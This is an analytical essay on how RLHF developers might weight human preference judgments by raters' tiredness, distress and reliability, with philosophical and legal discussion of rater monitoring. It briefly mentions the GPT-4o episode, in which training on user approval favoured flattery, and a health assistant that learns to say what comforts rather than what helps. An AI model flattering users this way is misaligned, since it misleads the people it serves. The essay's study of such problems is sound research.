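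The judge also consistently picked the wrong answer for some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify where this happened and reverse those scores. On the smaller dataset they used a much stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was 98% accurate and needed no such adjustment.

Horter and colleagues simulated a worse judge by adding random noise to the bias scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They compared how far β moved in the right direction when the judge was right with how far it moved in the wrong direction when the judge was wrong. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, so the correct adjustments were still slightly larger on average. But they only recalculated the β values and didn't train new models with them, so this is weak evidence that training would still work with such a poor judge.

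### When there is no correct answer

Most of the comparisons that still need human raters have no known correct answer. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* argues that non-attitudes and constructed preferences are widespread on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. A low β makes sense for a rater who has a preference but often fails to express it, and less sense for a rater with no preference, because there is no true score gap for the formula to recover.

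A judging model could still produce a number for such a comparison. Suppose 100 well-rested raters compare a comforting reply with a practical one, and 60 sincerely prefer the comforting one. The judge can't observe the raters. If it has learned that distressed people favour comfort, it may treat the choice itself as a sign of distress and flag all 60. With β = 0.05 for those choices and 0.95 for the other 40, the best-fitting scores put the practical reply 3.3 points ahead. With equal β, the comforting reply would lead by 0.4. The judge's assumption about why people prefer comfort would override the majority's preference, and the training data would still appear to consist of human judgments.

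The danger grows if the same judge reviews every comparison, since its opinions then affect all of them in the same direction, while a mistaken rater affects only their own labels. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism (see "Whether the rested judgment is the one to learn from"), but defend their method as applying only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. By that standard, the method shouldn't be used to decide which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

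A developer can estimate reliability on such questions without asking anyone which answer is right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes combining measures of a rater's consistency, such as over time, across wordings and across orders, into one score that scales the rater's part of the loss. It also proposes separating variation caused by inconsistency from variation caused by disagreement among consistent raters. A rater who always prefers the comforting reply would then keep full influence. These proposals weight whole raters and flag items, but a developer could calculate the same measures for each hour of a shift.

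### Adding hours worked and time limits

Conditions of work could enter Horter and colleagues' formula as extra terms. One possible version, which nobody has fitted to data, is:

β = logistic(k(θ − D) − a·h − c·u)

Here h is the number of hours since the rater's shift began, and u is the share of the text that the rater wouldn't have had time to read at an ordinary pace. The constants a and c set how much each condition lowers β. In Wen and colleagues' three-minute reading task, u would be about 0.8.

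If a were 0.5 per hour (an invented figure), a choice with D = 0.30 and no time pressure would have a β of 0.95 at the start of the shift, 0.73 after four hours and 0.27 after eight. On questions of taste, a developer could replace the judge's term with a constant. β would then depend only on the working conditions, not on which response the rater chose, so no model's judgment would affect the weights.

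A further test by Horter and colleagues on the smaller dataset suggests that this neutrality reduces accuracy. The trained model gave 54.6% correct answers when β depended on how biased the chosen answer looked, but 9.4% when β depended only on whether the question was likely to cause bias, which was no better than with a fixed β. In the second case, all the labels on a question had the same β, so the three biased labels still outweighed the correct one.

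Weighting by hours worked would fail in the same way if tired raters had made every judgment of a pair. But raters can judge the same pair after working different numbers of hours, which the test didn't allow for. If three raters chose one response after eight hours and a fresh rater chose the other, the tired raters' β values would total 0.81 and the fresh rater's would be 0.95. The first training step would then narrowly favour the fresh rater's choice, even if the tired raters were right, because the formula accounts only for when they judged.

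### The data needed to fit the formula

A developer estimating a and c would need the same records as for session weights, plus the start of each shift, any breaks, the time limit and the length of the text. Gold questions are again the simplest measure of accuracy. For pairs of equal difficulty, β is proportional to the log-odds of a correct answer. If raters get 88% right when rested (log-odds of 2) and 73% right in the ninth hour (log-odds of 1), β has halved.

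The table shows how many gold judgments each condition would need for a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 88%, assuming the judgments are independent.

| Accuracy in the ninth hour | β, if it is 1 when rested | Gold judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.50 | About 140 |
| 80% | 0.70 | About 440 |
| 85% | 0.87 | About 2,700 |

These numbers are manageable because all raters share a and c. A team of 500 could supply 2,700 judgments for each condition if each rater answered five or six gold questions per condition. Sharing the constants assumes everyone tires at the same rate, but some people may last much longer than others.

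Repeated pairs can replace gold questions where none exist. With the same β values as in the first row, raters would repeat their own choice 79% of the time when rested and 61% in the ninth hour, and about 130 repeated pairs per condition would be enough to detect the difference. Both judgments of a pair have to come from the same condition, on different days if necessary. A lower repeat rate shows only that choices have become less consistent. If tired raters always picked the longer response, their consistency would rise and the formula would give them a higher β.

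As with session weights, the developer would have to assign comparisons to different hours at random, choose at random which raters get more time, and make sure that the hardiest raters aren't the only ones working a ninth hour. Companies could do this with their existing workforce. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) come close to studying the time-limit term, because they simulate unreliable feedback using small language models and people working under time constraints. They favour a different remedy, improving the example answers that a model learns to imitate.

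### Errors that a lower β describes badly

A lower β may not correctly describe the effect of haste. Hosseini and colleagues contrast it with the older random-reversal formula, in which a rater reverses a fixed share of choices however easy the pair is. Gold questions of varying difficulty could show which formula fits. If hurried raters get 73% right on pairs with a gap of two points, a lower β predicts 88% on pairs with a gap of four points, while the reversal formula predicts 79%. *When Human Preferences Flip* already lets the chance of reversal vary with the prompt and responses, and a developer could make it depend on hours and time limits too.

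Neither formula describes raters who lean in one direction. In the invented case, distress raises the share of raters choosing a comforting reply from 50% to 65%. If distressed raters judge a pair alongside many others, lowering their β reduces their effect on the score. But if they are the only ones who judge it, and the developer sets their β to 0.1, the best-fitting score gap grows from 0.6 points to 6.2. A low β means that raters hardly notice differences in quality, so a 65% majority implies a very large difference. A reward model trained for only a few passes over the data may stop well short of that gap, but more training would move it closer.

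A developer could instead model what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback in light of evaluators' possibly mistaken beliefs about what an AI system did. Suppose a rater runs out of time and never reaches the false claim at the end of a long answer. The rater's choice may still be a good judgment of the part they read. Lowering β would discard much of that information, whereas a belief model would apply the judgment to the text the rater had seen. The developer would need to know where the rater stopped reading, which mouse tracking can record. According to the paper, feedback can remain ambiguous even with a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

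## Whether the rested judgment is the one to learn from

A method that lowers β for tired raters assumes that their rested choices are closer to what the model should learn. Choice data can't establish this. If a rater picks a practical reply at 10 a.m. and a comforting one at 6 p.m., the data show only that the choices differ. Treating the second as an error means deciding which judgments count. Moral philosophers make a similar decision when they choose which of people's judgments to test their theories against.

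### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment

The classic case for being selective comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) that moral principles be tested against the "considered judgments" of competent judges. A competent judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the facts, keeps an open mind and understands the interests in conflict, preferably from experience. Rawls added further conditions because a competent person can still judge badly on a given occasion. The table compares these conditions with a typical rating job.

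| Rawls's condition | His reason | In preference rating |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't be punished for the decision or gain from it. | Fear and partiality get in the way of justice. | Fails if pay or future work depends on agreeing with others |
| The case is real, familiar and not especially hard. | People have had a chance to think about such problems. | Often fails, since contractors usually judge replies to other people's prompts |
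| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides. | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision. | Fails under a tight time limit |
| The judge feels certain. | Judgments that seem confused even to the judge are less worth studying. | Fails for close calls |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places. | Disagreement among competent people removes grounds for confidence. | Often fails |
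| The judge isn't consciously applying a principle. | A principle can't be tested on judgments it produced. | May fail if raters follow detailed guidelines |

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He thought such judgments were likely to be mistaken or too influenced by self-interest. Considered judgments are those made in circumstances "where the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake do not ...". Tiredness is a very common excuse, and *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds it to Rawls's list, along with intoxication.

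Rawls's reasoning therefore supports giving less weight to a judgment from the ninth hour of a shift, but it doesn't support every way of doing so. He refused to define competent judges by what they conclude, because then their agreement with a principle would not be evidence for it. A weight based on hours worked is consistent with that rule, but Horter and colleagues' β is not, because it depends on which response the rater chose. Rawls also treated disagreement differently from most weighting schemes. If competent judges split over a type of case, he set aside all of their judgments on it, whereas weighting by agreement keeps the majority's judgments and discounts the others.

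Other philosophers reject any advance selection of judgments. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that strong emotion can draw attention to an injustice that people overlook when they are calm. They also quote de Maagt's example that when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed might well have been hesitant or upset. Rawls's conditions would have excluded that judgment. A person could also calmly and confidently believe something monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports a further objection, that a theory meant to describe people's moral capacity defeats its own purpose if it leaves out some of their moral judgments.

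Rechnitzer and Schmidt would let in every sincere judgment and consider the person's mood later, when deciding which judgments to revise. Their method lets a person defend a shaky judgment by finding reasons for it. A reliability weight also keeps the judgment in the data, but a rater whose choice gets a weight of 0.2 has no chance to defend it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt leave open whether selecting judgments in advance might be justified as a shortcut when time is short, and a developer with a training deadline could appeal to that.

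### What a person would want if clear-headed

Another argument for the rested judgment concerns a person's own good. People often want things because they are misinformed or confused, so many philosophers tie a person's good to what that person would want under better conditions. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes actual preferences, which people have now, from informed preferences, which they can form with accurate information and careful thought, and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited mental ability. The economist John Harsanyi's version of the ideal includes being in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice", which presumably rules out exhaustion.

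Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories appeal because the person's own motivations still determine what is good for them, however idealised the conditions. On this view, a developer who prefers a rater's morning choice to their evening choice isn't replacing the rater's opinion with an expert's.

Critics doubt that the idealised person is a good guide to the real one. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he objects that the limitations it removes help shape how people value things. Rosati (1995) calls the imagined self an "Ideal Advisor" and questions its authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden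 argue that there is no general reason to think people contain an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences.

These objections are strongest against assuming perfect knowledge and unlimited intelligence. Assuming eight hours' sleep is a much smaller idealisation, and it doesn't require an imaginary person, because raters are rested most mornings and a developer can ask them then about the previous evening's choice. Fumagalli also replies that preferences can count as informed by meeting standards of information and consistency, without assuming an inner agent who holds them.

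He illustrates this with a rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel. One option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with circumstances that have no bearing on the person's welfare, the rule doesn't settle which option is better, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Under this rule, when morning and evening choices differ, the developer can favour the morning choice only by showing that the evening choice was a mistake.

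### A missed error and a wish for comfort

Suppose a rater near the end of a shift compares two answers about a medicine. One gives the wrong maximum dose in its last paragraph, and the rater picks it because it is friendlier and they never reached the end. This choice is a demonstrable mistake, because the rater was trying to pick the better answer and would almost certainly switch if they saw the dose. Under every view above, including Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule, the developer may discount the choice.

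Being rested matters only because it makes a correct judgment more likely, so the rested judgment has no special authority even here. If the tired rater had noticed the wrong dose and a rested colleague had missed it, the tired rater would have been right. A developer who can check the dose directly doesn't need to know whether the rater was rested.

Suppose a user writes that her father has died and she can't face arranging the funeral. One reply comforts her and the other lists what to do first. A rater who lost a parent last month and is still distressed picks the comforting reply, while a calm colleague picks the list. No reference book can settle which reply is better, and the bereaved rater may know something that the colleague doesn't.

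Some experiments support that possibility. *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011) found that people who had just been made to feel excluded judged social pain to be more severe than other people did. It concluded that people who aren't in such pain underestimate it. The experiments didn't involve preference raters, and the conclusion assumes that the excluded people were closer to the truth. But the experiments show that being calm also systematically affects how people judge others' pain, so a developer can't assume that a calm state is neutral.

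Rawls's account of competence partly supports both raters. He valued direct experience of the interests at stake, which favours the bereaved rater. But he also warned judges against judging what an interest means to others by their own preferences. The bereaved rater might be choosing the reply they once needed, when this user has asked about arrangements.

The source of the distress therefore matters. Grief may help a rater understand a grieving user, but distress from hours of reading abusive text does not help a rater judge how a student wants an essay corrected. If that distress makes the rater favour a gentler correction, the developer has good reason to discount the effect. A scale that records only the level of distress, such as "7 out of 10", would not distinguish between the two raters.

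A rater who prefers the comforting reply may also be wrong about its effects. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Which replies help over time is a factual question that neither the calm rater nor the distressed one can answer by comparing two texts. A developer would learn more by asking bereaved users some weeks later which kind of reply had helped them.

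### Users are tired and upset too

People consult assistants late at night, during arguments and after bad news. A model that learns only from rested raters may serve them badly, for example by giving an exhausted parent eight paragraphs when a short answer would help more. A developer who wants the model to help people in these states might want more judgments from tired and upset raters.

The objection can be stated statistically, using invented figures because there is little public evidence on how often people use assistants while upset. Suppose upset users send 30% of the messages on some topic, but upset raters make only 10% of the judgments. As in the earlier example, 65% of upset people and 50% of calm people prefer the comforting reply.

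| Treatment of upset raters' judgments | Weighted share preferring comfort |
|---|---|
| Weight of 0.5, treating them as unreliable | 50.8% |
| Equal weight | 51.5% |
| Weight of 3, with 0.78 for calm raters, to match users | 54.5% |

A developer concerned about reliability would halve the weight of these judgments, and one concerned about representing users would triple it. The differences are small here, but training can amplify them.

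A tired rater is a poor stand-in for a tired user. A contractor in the ninth hour of work might be judging a coding answer meant for someone who is well rested. The user's condition should affect the response, and it often shows in the conversation, where a rested rater can take it into account. Tired users may want a shorter answer, but they still want it to be as accurate. They are also less likely to notice errors, so it matters more that someone alert has checked the answer.

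This reply works well for accuracy and less well for tone, because a calm rater has to imagine what an upset user needs. It also fails when the raters are the users. If ChatGPT asks someone at two in the morning which of two responses is better, the response has to suit the state that person is in. Discounting their answer would remove some of the best evidence about what people want at that hour. But the answer is only evidence of what they liked at the time, and the GPT-4o episode showed that users' approval can favour flattery.

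A single average also cannot suit users who want different things, whatever the weighting. If upset users want comfort and calm users want instructions, the model should learn to give each group what it wants. To learn this, it needs comparisons that include enough of the conversation to tell the groups apart.

### The charge of paternalism

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism, because it lets a language model determine the truth "despite explicit feedback". They assume that people have true preferences, which cognitive biases can hide, and ask what it means to recover a preference that nobody expressed. They limit the method to well-documented biases. They also argue that mental shortcuts save people effort, but that a language model needs them less and may pass the resulting errors on to its users. In an earlier study they cite, people sometimes preferred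 a machine to follow the intent behind an instruction instead of its literal wording.

Paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Most contractors are giving an opinion about what would be better for somebody else, so a developer who doubts that opinion is more like a court doubting a witness than a parent overruling a child. The charge of paternalism fits better when users compare replies to their own questions, because the developer then overrides what they said they wanted for themselves.

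Discounting a contractor's judgment can still be disrespectful if it means dismissing their testimony because of how they felt, without considering whether they were right. One way to judge an intervention is to ask whether the rater would accept it after hearing the reason. A rater who failed to notice the wrong dose probably would. The bereaved rater might answer that grief made the better reply obvious. A developer who still discounts that rater's choice has replaced the rater's view with a theory about grief.

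Who decides how much each judgment counts also matters. If a team decides that judgments after the eighth hour count for half, raters and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. They would find it much harder to challenge millions of separate scores from a judging model. But treating all judgments equally is also a choice, and it gives a judgment that missed an error as much influence on future users as a careful one. The most defensible interventions correct mistakes that the raters themselves would recognise.

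### How weighting by agreement silences a minority

Weighting can reduce the influence of a whole group, which is a separate problem from paternalism about individual choices. Methods that estimate raters' reliability from their agreement with each other make people with unusual values look careless.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters who all judge the same comparisons, 80 share one set of values and 20 share another. All are equally careful and record their own view 95% of the time. The two groups want the same response on ordinary pairs and opposite responses on value-laden ones. Each rater's weight in the table is the log-odds weight from the section on reliability, calculated from how often they agree with the majority's choice. Members of the larger group agree with the majority 95% of the time on both kinds of pair, so their weight is always 2.94.

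| Value-laden share of pairs | Minority raters' agreement with the majority | Weight of each minority rater | Minority's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 20% |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 13% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 8% |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 | Votes count in reverse |

When 40% of the pairs are value-laden, a fifth of the raters have only 3% of the influence. If the developer uses these figures as loss weights, the score gap on a value-laden pair grows from 1.2 to 2.5 points in the majority's favour, and the reward model represents a contested question as nearly settled.

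The same weights apply to all other comparisons. The minority raters spot a wrong dose as well as anyone, but their judgments on such pairs count for an eighth as much as their colleagues'. In the last row, the method treats a correct judgment from them as evidence for the wrong answer. Most standard checks would miss this because the majority also supplies most of the test data.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) handles dissent differently, by training a model to predict whether each annotator would label a new online comment toxic or acceptable. A developer then specifies a jury, for example by reserving some seats for women or Black people, and the system predicts the verdict of jurors who fit that description. When practitioners chose their own diverse juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

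In the example above, a randomly chosen jury of 12 would include two or three minority raters, who would usually lose the vote. A developer could give them six seats on questions that affect them most. The method can't show that six is the right number, but somebody has to choose the number openly, whereas weighting raters by agreement involves a similar choice that nobody notices. The jurors' votes are still predictions, which will be poor for people who have labelled very little.

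Later work has continued to model people individually. In 2025, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues ran a competition on learning from disagreement that tested systems partly on how well they predicted individual annotators' labels for tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. Li and colleagues found in *PluriHarms* (2026) that personalised methods predicted people's harm scores better but still left much room for improvement. Sun and colleagues extended the approach to preferences with a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few comparisons.

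None of this work solves the problem of rater state. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even researchers who want to preserve diverse preferences usually assume each recorded answer is a preference. A model of one annotator can accurately reproduce the choices that person made while half asleep. Jury learning addresses whose judgments count, but a developer still needs a way to decide which of a person's judgments represent them.

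### Weighting by self-agreement

Weighting raters by how often they repeat their own choices avoids the result in the table. If everyone records their own view 95% of the time, members of both groups repeat their choices on 90.5% of comparisons (0.95² + 0.05²), so they all get the same weight and the minority keeps its 20% share.

Weighting raters by how consistently they repeat their judgments reduces the influence of those who see merit on both sides. Suppose half of the raters choose response A 95% of the time, and the other half are torn but choose B 70% of the time. The torn raters give the same answer twice only 58% of the time. If weights run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect repetition, the firm raters get 0.81 and the torn raters 0.16, which raises support for A from 62.5% to 84%. The torn raters' 70–30 split already reflects their weak preference, so the weighting discounts them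 twice for the same uncertainty.

Self-agreement can also be linked to people's opinions. If the link in *PluriHarms* between consistency and higher harm scores is real, weighting by consistency would make a model stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. Demographic traits barely predicted consistency, so there is no evidence that such weights would mainly reduce one social group's influence. But with only 100 raters, the researchers couldn't rule out small effects.

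A developer can avoid some of this by measuring self-agreement only on clear questions. A rater who contradicts themselves on those is probably careless or confused, but one who changes their answers only on hard questions, as people did in the kidney study, may be thinking them through. The clear questions should not depend on values, or the minority will fail them too.

Another remedy, so far untested, is to give every rater the same total influence and move weight only between that person's own judgments. If a rater made 50 comparisons while rested and 50 while tired, each rested one could have a weight of 1.5 and each tired one 0.5, which keeps the rater's total at 100. Raters who could only work at night would then have as much influence as their colleagues, and so would raters with minority views. On questions of tone, the developer could leave all the weights at 1, so that the bereaved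 rater's choice would count in full. But someone who guesses all day would also keep as much influence as everyone else, so the developer would still need gold questions to find them.

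## Law, privacy and discrimination in screening raters by mental state

Giving a rater's rested judgments more weight than their tired ones requires a record of when they were tired. A company could get one by logging response times, asking raters how they feel, watching them through a webcam or recording their brain signals. All four methods are error-prone (see the section on response time and behaviour), and they are less accurate for some raters than for others.

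| Practice | What the company collects | Who a wrong reading could harm most |
|---|---|---|
| Logging response times | Seconds per comparison, pauses, sometimes mouse movements | People who read slowly because of dyslexia, a second language or a screen reader |
| Asking about tiredness | The rater's own answers, with name and time | People who answer honestly, especially those with a chronic illness or a baby at home |
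| Inferring emotion from a webcam | Video of the face and room, and a label such as "stressed" | People whose expressions the software misreads, such as some autistic people |
| Measuring brain signals | Electrical activity at the scalp | People with a neurological condition or on medication that alters the signal |

The law treats these practices very differently, and a rater's protection depends on where they work and whether they are an employee. Legislators wrote few of the rules with preference raters in mind, so applying them takes some interpretation.

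### Logging response times

A log of how long each comparison took looks like any other work record, and none of the laws discussed here bans it outright. In the EU, a log that identifies the rater is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company needs a legal basis for keeping it, must tell raters about it, and may not keep more data than it needs.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, sets stricter limits. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its preamble mentions online microwork such as tagging. Its data rules protect self-employed people and those who work through subcontractors, provided they do the work in the EU. The directive does not cover users who compare two ChatGPT responses without pay. It might not cover a vendor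 with salaried raters in an office either, because the preamble says a platform should play a significant role in matching customers with individual workers.

Article 7 forbids these platforms from processing personal data to infer a worker's health, disability, or emotional or psychological state. A platform may therefore record that a rater spent four seconds on two long responses, and check the judgment for carelessness. But if it uses that timing to infer that the rater is exhausted or upset, it has probably broken the rule.

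The directive doesn't define "psychological state", so it's unclear exactly what the term covers. A company that fits the drift-diffusion model to a rater's response times and labels the rater "tired" is inferring a state, whereas one that uses gold questions to find that the rater is right 73% of the time in the ninth hour is measuring the work. Discounting everyone's judgments after the eighth hour is safer still, because the rule uses only working time and draws no conclusion about any one person. The directive also bars platforms from collecting data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, which rules out sleep trackers.

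EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which draws on a count by the news site EUobserver. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had listed eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so a rater in Germany can't yet enforce Article 7 against a platform, although the GDPR applies there directly.

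In the United States, timing people's work is ordinary performance measurement. However, California privacy regulations in effect since January 2026 require larger businesses to carry out a risk assessment if they use automated processing and systematic observation to infer a worker's performance, mental health or reliability. The rule also covers independent contractors, and a reliability weight based on response times would seem to require such an assessment.

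### Asking raters how tired they are

A daily question such as "How tired are you, from 1 to 10?" lets raters decide what to disclose, but it is legally riskier than a timer. The GDPR gives special protection to data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Six months of answers could point to insomnia, depression or pregnancy, even though a single answer may reveal nothing about the rater's health.

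A company may process health data only under one of a few exceptions. One is explicit consent, which must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2020 guidelines that employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. An employer would therefore normally need another ground, such as a legal duty to protect health at work.

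The law restricts platforms even more. The Platform Work Directive bars their automated systems from processing any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, including data the worker volunteers, and its preamble rejects consent as a basis for processing because workers and platforms are so unequal. The ban clearly covers questions about distress. A court could easily decide that it covers tiredness too, since raters' tiredness comes from hours of reading and judging, though a platform might argue that tiredness is physical, as the EU's AI Act assumes.

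The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars US employers from requiring an employee to take a medical examination, or asking whether the employee has a disability, unless doing so is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Guidance issued in 2000 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these rules, allows an employer to ask someone who looks tired whether they feel all right, or how they are doing after a bereavement, but not to routinely ask employees about prescription medicines. Asking raters to score their tiredness is therefore probably lawful, but pressing a rater to explain a run of high scores could amount to asking about a disability. These limits protect employees, but many raters are independent contractors.

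### Inferring emotion from a webcam

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

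The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, interpret "workplace" broadly enough to cover virtual workspaces, self-employed people and job applicants, so the ban protects a contractor who rates from home. However, the guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, eye movements or the way a person types. The wording of the ban contains no such limit, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read it more widely.

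Detecting fatigue, however, isn't emotion recognition, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue with pain as a physical state. The preamble gives the examples of pilots and drivers, whose tiredness can cause accidents, but its wording doesn't limit the exclusion to them. The table applies the Commission's examples to raters.

| What an AI system infers about a rater | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
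| Which paragraph the rater is looking at | Outside, like tracking students' gaze in an online exam |
| Tiredness, from drooping eyelids | Outside, as a physical state |
| Boredom or stress, from the face | Inside |
| Distress, from typing rhythm | Inside |
| Distress, from the wording of the rater's comments | Outside, because text isn't biometric data |

One webcam could supply the data for the first three inferences. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers software that detects emotion only as a secondary function. A tool that checks a rater's identity and also scores their mood would raise that question.

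Rating work is very unlikely to qualify for the safety exception, because a wrong training label isn't the kind of danger the exception covers. The Commission accepts monitoring of stress or poor concentration where it would create a specific danger, as with hazardous machines or chemicals, and even then the employer may not use the data to assess performance. It rejects general stress monitoring and tools for detecting burnout or depression.

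A fatigue camera that the ban doesn't cover still has to comply with the GDPR and, on a platform, with the limits on psychological data. It would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act, as would most AI for monitoring and evaluating workers. The article reproduced by SpringLex will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. That duty doesn't apply yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of high-risk rules.

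No US federal law bans emotion recognition at work. Illinois comes closest to regulating it through its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Courts have disagreed about whether the act covers face scans that can't identify anyone, so it may not apply to some emotion software. The act also lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job, and EU regulators distrust consent given under that kind of pressure.

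### Measuring brain signals

Scalp electrodes record much more than a company would need to estimate mental load. The recording can show signs of epilepsy and the effects of sedatives, so a company in the EU would struggle to argue that it isn't health data. The European Commission also lists these recordings among biometric data, so an AI system that used them to detect a rater's boredom or distress would be illegal. Mental load is harder to classify, since it is neither an emotion in the ordinary sense nor a physical state like pain. This matters less for raters who work through a platform, where mental load would almost certainly count as a psychological state.

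Under the ADA, a brain recording is probably a medical examination. The EEOC listed it as an example in a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices, although a fact sheet isn't law and the agency's leadership changed the following month. An employer that requires a medical examination must show business necessity, which usually takes evidence about the particular employee's ability to do the job. Testing every rater each morning to get cleaner training data would therefore be hard to defend.

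Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to protect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in a person's nervous system. Colorado's law doesn't cover people acting as employees, and California's mainly gives them rights to know about the data, delete it and limit some uses. California's definition also excludes anything inferred from other sources, so a mental-load score based on typing isn't neural data there, even if it estimates the same thing a headset would measure.

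### Raters in Kenya and India

Much labelling work takes place outside the EU and the US. The workers who filtered toxic text for OpenAI, for example, were in Kenya, where the Data Protection Act of 2019 is in one respect stricter than the GDPR. Under the Act, only a health-care provider or someone with a legal duty of professional secrecy may take responsibility for processing health data, which includes data about mental health, so a vendor's quality manager may not. Whether a tiredness score counts as health data is debatable under both laws, but if it does, workers' signed consent would not allow a company to process it in Kenya without a qualified person in charge.

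The Kenyan Act also requires companies to notify people in writing of significant decisions made solely by software, and lets them ask the company to reconsider. Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 forbids direct and indirect discrimination against employees on grounds that include disability, language and "mental status". If a vendor dismissed a rater for seeming too distressed, the rater might have a claim on the ground of mental status.

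Enforcing these rights is harder when the vendor is in Nairobi and the developer is abroad. In 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had worked for the contractor Sama to pursue their case against Meta, so using a vendor doesn't always protect the client from being sued. A developer based in the EU that controls the data must follow the GDPR wherever its raters live.

India offers less protection. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no separate category for health data, and it lets employers process employees' data for employment purposes without consent. Rules issued in November 2025 gave companies 18 months before the Act's main duties began. A developer that found a monitoring method unlawful in Europe could therefore be tempted to move the work elsewhere, and the raters there would probably be poorer and less able to object.

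### What a tiredness score can pick up by mistake

Suppose a company flags any judgment that takes a rater more than seven minutes, on the theory that tired people slow down. Most raters average five minutes, but a tenth of them average six and a half because they have dyslexia or are working in a second language. If times vary with a standard deviation of one minute in both groups and everyone is rested, the rule flags 2% of the ordinary readers' judgments and 31% of the slow readers', so the slow readers get 60% of the flags despite being 10% of the team.

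Comparing each rater with their own usual speed removes that error, but it doesn't help people whose condition changes from hour to hour or day to day. A drug for attention deficit disorder can wear off in the afternoon, chronic pain flares up, and the parent of a newborn may be slow one day and not the next. The score may accurately reflect that these people are working less well, but a company that cut raters' hours because of it would mainly affect disabled people and carers.

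EU equality law and the ADA both restrict rules that apply to everyone but disadvantage disabled people, unless the employer can justify the rules. In *Bervidi* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to an employee caring for a disabled child. The ADA also entitles disabled employees to reasonable accommodation, which for a rater might mean a longer time limit. But a rater who doesn't know that speed affects how much their ratings count has no reason to ask for more time.

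If the weight given to a rater's feedback affects only training, the rater loses no pay and employment law may offer no remedy. But the model still learns less from people who are ill or caring for someone.

### Lost pay and hidden tiredness

Even a fairly accurate detector becomes unfair if it runs all day. If it checks raters every hour and wrongly flags a rested one 10% of the time, a rater who stays rested through an eight-hour shift has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A company that sent people home after one flag would take pay from more than half of its rested raters.

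The Platform Work Directive would require a human, not an automated system, to make any decision to restrict a worker's account, and its preamble counts cutting off access to tasks as a restriction. The worker can ask for reasons and a review, but the platform has two weeks to reply, which is a long wait for someone who depends on this week's earnings.

Raters who expect to lose money by admitting they are tired will hide it, and their self-reports then stop being useful. As an invented example, suppose raters are seriously tired in 10% of their working hours. If they can admit this safely, 80% of tired raters do, and 5% of rested raters also say they are tired. Only about 2% of those who say they are fine are then seriously tired. If admitting tiredness means going home unpaid, perhaps only 10% of tired raters admit it, and 1% of rested raters say they are tired. About 9% of those who say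 they are fine are then seriously tired, which is close to the 10% expected without asking.

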